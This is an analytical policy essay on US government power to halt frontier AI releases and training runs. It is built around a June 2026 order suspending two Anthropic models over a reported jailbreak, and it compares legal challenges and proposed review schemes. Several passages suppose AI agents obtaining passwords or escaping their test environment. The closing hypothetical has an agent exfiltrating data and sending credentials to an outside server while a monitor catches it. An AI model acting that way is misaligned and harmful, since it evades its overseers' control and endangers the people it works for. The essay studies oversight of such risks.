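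The US government has come closest to halting a training run against a developer's will with its June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's finished models. The order lasted 18 days, and Anthropic ended it through negotiation.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable, the public version, had extra safeguards that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. The American and British governments reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank.

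Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what followed. On Thursday evening Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they called and demanded that it take down both models within 90 minutes because of an unspecified national-security threat. The written order arrived at 5.21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The models therefore seem to have still been available when the 90-minute deadline passed, and Anthropic complied within five hours of receiving a legal order.

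Under the order, Anthropic needed a licence from the Commerce Department to let any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, use either model. A Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026) quotes the order as applying "until further notice". Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order stopped access to finished models, not training, but it could still have slowed research because many of Anthropic's foreign-born staff needed the models for their work.

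The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, so outsiders had to guess its legal basis until Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, which is a poor fit for an order covering every foreign national.

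Both grounds also require an export. Commerce had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights. The same rules don't treat giving a foreign national finished software as an export, even though a skilled person can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it. That would count against Commerce if it argued that access is an export because foreign companies can train their own models on the answers.

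Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the law fits the weights themselves much better. This could affect training, because engineers on a run may handle the weights directly, and Commerce could bar the foreign nationals among them from doing so. A developer that depended on those engineers might then have to pause the run, even though the order would not mention training.

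The government's main reason was the jailbreak. According to David Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein summarises, the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Nolan (2026) reports that officials also worried about unauthorised Chinese access. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed other departments had not formally reviewed the order. Those departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said private letters of this kind did not require their review.

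Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new frontier releases. Anthropic later tested eight other models and found that all eight could produce the most worrying result in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. Anthropic was judging its own product, but an outside security specialist who read the report also thought the government had overreacted. If they were right, the order was factually mistaken as well as poorly explained.

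Commerce lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it allowed a list of trusted organisations, and Anthropic's foreign employees, to use Mythos. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had by then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

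According to Perez, existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this gradual, evidence-based return. Nobody had set the conditions beforehand. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the letter withdrawing the licence requirement, which recorded three broad commitments by Anthropic to fix security risks, agree release standards and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The letter gave no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

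One department therefore issued the order, decided when to lift it and housed the centre that tested the safeguards. It acted three days after the release, so combining these powers does not always make officials slow to change course. However, the earlier review had been voluntary, and nobody had signed a formal approval they would have had to defend.

### A delay with nothing to appeal

On 26 June OpenAI announced that its new GPT-5.6 models would go first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. According to Quartz (2026), two White House offices had asked for the delay, and Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI wrote that this arrangement should not become the long-term default. It released the models more widely on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

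OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit their models if they did not follow the path in Executive Order 14,409, which is supposed to be voluntary. A request in those circumstances can delay a model as effectively as an order, but it need not include evidence or an end date, and a court has no order to review.

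If safeguards applied only to formal orders, officials would have a reason to make informal requests instead. A law could require officials to publish any request to delay a run or a release, and the name of the person who made it, within a few days of making it.

### Political use, vague triggers and favours to rivals

The best evidence that a government might misuse a stop power comes from a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. In February and March 2026, after the company sought limits on that use, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared it a supply-chain risk. They ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Fortune (2026) reports that on 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for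 its criticism. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record offered to justify the measures "slim".

It is harder to tell whether the June order was also retaliation. Hegseth celebrated it publicly, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills. But the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks later, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic after a technical fix. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials blamed Anthropic for failing to "honor" the executive order, even though the scheme was voluntary. A published finding would have let outsiders judge whether the danger justified the June order.

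Critics also object to vague triggers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, asks whether the government can now switch off a model every time someone reports a flaw. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) raise similar doubts about lawmakers' kill-switch plans, because it remains unclear who would use the switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

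Cato opposes an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, but considers the current arrangement worse in some ways, because a formal regulator at least has to give technical reasons and let companies contest them. Cato therefore wants Congress to clearly limit what officials can do, which would help a developer whose training run they wanted to halt.

Writing for the American Enterprise Institute a month before the June order, Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that government approval would favour established companies and give the public a false sense of security. He would rather rely on companies' own judgement, backed by lawsuits when they cause harm. His example is Anthropic's decision in April not to release an earlier Mythos model to the public. OpenAI's staff provided a counterexample that summer by letting their agents' hacking test continue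 after an alert.

Rivals could also abuse a stop power by reporting one another. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, objects that a competitor's private report led to the shutdown without independent validation or a public written record. Such reports should still be considered, because competitors are among the few people who can find serious flaws. A better rule would let anyone report a danger but require confirmation from someone with no stake in the company or its rivals before a halt could last.

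### Constitutional challenges

A developer could challenge a halt in an American court on several grounds, including procedural due process, the right to fair notice and a hearing when the government takes something away. *Governing AI R&D: A Legal Framework for Constraining Dangerous AI*, a 2025 legal study, concludes that approval rules may raise this issue. It also concludes that equal-protection challenges to limits on releasing models are unlikely to succeed, and it finds no substantive due process problem. In a real emergency, courts generally let officials act before a hearing if one follows promptly. A three-day halt with a hearing at the end should therefore be easier to defend than an indefinite one.

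A company could also challenge a halt on free speech grounds. Requiring permission to release a model is somewhat like requiring permission to publish a book, which American courts seldom accept. The argument seems weaker for a training run, because the public learns nothing from a half-trained model that nobody outside the company has used. But Judge Lin's ruling suggests that a halt meant to punish a company for its opinions would be illegal at any stage.

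The June order was most vulnerable under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. The doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's decision in February 2026 to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, relied on the doctrine when it sued over the order on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company also planned to seek an injunction, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which presumably removed most of the urgency. An old export law stretched to cover a training run would face the same objection, which a new statute expressly covering training would largely answer.

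Ordinary litigation may be too slow to save a halted training run. Judge Lin ruled six months after the first measures against Anthropic, which is enough time for three consecutive 60-day runs. Judges can grant temporary relief much sooner, but a developer would need to persuade one to overrule officials who say that national security is at stake.

### Act first, review soon afterwards

Supporters of a fast stop power reply that a hearing before a halt would often come too late. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz believes there was no real jailbreak and that the government handled the affair badly. He still argues that the White House must be able to demand that a model go offline for a good reason, and that it should get some deference when it claims an emergency.

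This argument is persuasive when an agent has already obtained passwords or left its test environment, because the agent can do more damage while lawyers argue. It is much less persuasive when the concern is a test score that has been rising for weeks. It doesn't justify refusing to review a halt after it has begun, because the run stays stopped during the review.

Prompt review might make developers more willing to obey a halt. Colgan and colleagues expect that officials would need a court to overcome a company's refusal. If so, a company that refused could have a judge consider the halt before it stopped training, while one that obeyed would have to challenge the halt afterwards. The longer a company that obeyed had to wait for a hearing, the more attractive refusal would become.

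The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, lets a developer challenge a halt after it has been ordered, but on terms that favour the government. The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and a request left unanswered counts as refused. The developer can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

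Rasser proposes an independent agency with its own funding, built around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It could spend up to 72 hours checking an urgent claim, then impose a temporary order while outside experts validated the finding. The agency would have to give written reasons within 30 days, and the order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

| | June 2026 directive | AI Kill Switch Act | Rasser's agency |
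|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Legal grounds, but no specific finding given to Anthropic | A determination that a covered incident has occurred | An independently validated finding for any lasting order |
| Time limit | None | None | A written decision within 30 days |
| Who reviews the order | Commerce, in private talks | The same Secretary, then a court | The courts |
| If the reviewer does nothing | The order continues | The order continues | The order lapses if the agency misses its deadline |
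| Conditions for a restart | Negotiated during the halt | Not stated | A mitigation plan that the agency has validated |

Rasser's plan concerns released models and would need changes to cover training runs. He thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would compare each claim with tests it had done before release. It might have no such tests of a model halfway through training unless it examined checkpoints regularly. The centre has only about 30 staff and would have to hire many more to do this. Waiting three days for the first order would also be dangerous if an agent had escaped. The short emergency stop that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would cover those three days.

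The default when reviewers do nothing should depend on how long the halt has lasted, because a mistaken halt does more harm the longer it goes on. For 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, three idle days cost $14.4 million and 30 days cost $144 million, before counting any lost lead over rivals. If reviewers don't act, a halt could reasonably stay in force for the first few days but expire after a few weeks. Otherwise officials might leave it in place indefinitely, since anyone who lifts a halt takes the blame if something goes wrong. The countdown should pause while a developer withholds evidence, or the developer could end the halt by stalling.

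The evidence required could follow a published scale. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting one for jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could discover it. According to Anthropic, the June jailbreak would have scored very low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. A scale for training would need other measures, such as whether an agent had left its environment and whether the developer could still monitor it. Officials would have to write or approve this scale, since companies have an interest in one that rates few incidents as severe.

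Reviewers should also examine some decisions not to halt. If they reviewed only halts, inspectors could be faulted only for stopping runs and would soon become reluctant to stop them. A minister might also lift a halt to help a friendly company or order one to hurt a critic, so anyone who overrides the inspector should have to publish their name and reasons.

### An invented warning on day 23

Suppose a licensing office has approved a 60-day reinforcement-learning run on 100,000 chips. An inspector from a different body can halt the run for 72 hours, and only an independent panel can extend the halt. On day 23, a monitor detects an agent sending data through an internet service that the developer had told the licensing office was closed.

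| Time since the warning | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The monitor pages the developer's on-call staff |
| 30 minutes | They cannot rule out a breach, but a manager signs an override and the run continues |
| 1 hour | The inspector, who receives a copy of every override, orders a halt and states the evidence in a paragraph |
| 1 hour 15 minutes | Engineers have saved a checkpoint, stopped the jobs and cancelled the agent's passwords |
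| 6 hours | The developer receives the full evidence and appeals; the run stays stopped |
| 24 hours | The licensing office gives the panel its file, which shows that it never tested whether the service was closed |
| 48 hours | The panel questions the developer and the inspector |
| 73 hours | The halt ends unless the panel has extended it in writing |

If the agent was only downloading a software update that an engineer had allowed but not recorded, the developer might prove this within 12 hours. The panel should then be able to lift the halt at once. Eleven idle hours would cost $2.2 million, instead of $14.4 million for the full 72.

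If the agent had sent passwords to an outside server, the panel would extend the halt. Restart conditions written before the run began might require the developer to close the service, cancel the stolen passwords, return to a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared, and pass a test chosen by the inspector. The panel would decide whether the developer had met these conditions, so the inspector could not keep adding new ones.

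The other schemes would handle this warning differently. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the developer would have up to 15 days to report the incident, and the Secretary's power might not cover training. Rasser's agency could take until about the 73rd hour to issue its first order. A directive like the one in June could arrive within a day, but the developer would not know how long it would last or what would end it.

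Even in the invented scheme, the licensing office and the inspector could clash. The developer might argue that the office had already accepted its test environment and that the inspector had no right to reopen the question. The law would have to state that an earlier approval does not prevent a halt based on new evidence. The office might also suspend the licence, embarrassed that it had relied on an untested assumption, and the developer would then face two halts, two sets of conditions and two appeals. Having the panel decide whether to lift both halts would avoid this.

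The panel and the licensing office could also clash after the panel had lifted the halt. Closing the service would change the set-up that the office had approved. If every change needed fresh approval, as most do in the select agent programme, the office could keep the run stopped for weeks by doing nothing, a power nobody had meant to give it. The law could instead treat repairs ordered by the panel as approved unless the office objected within, say, 48 hours, and let the panel settle any objection.
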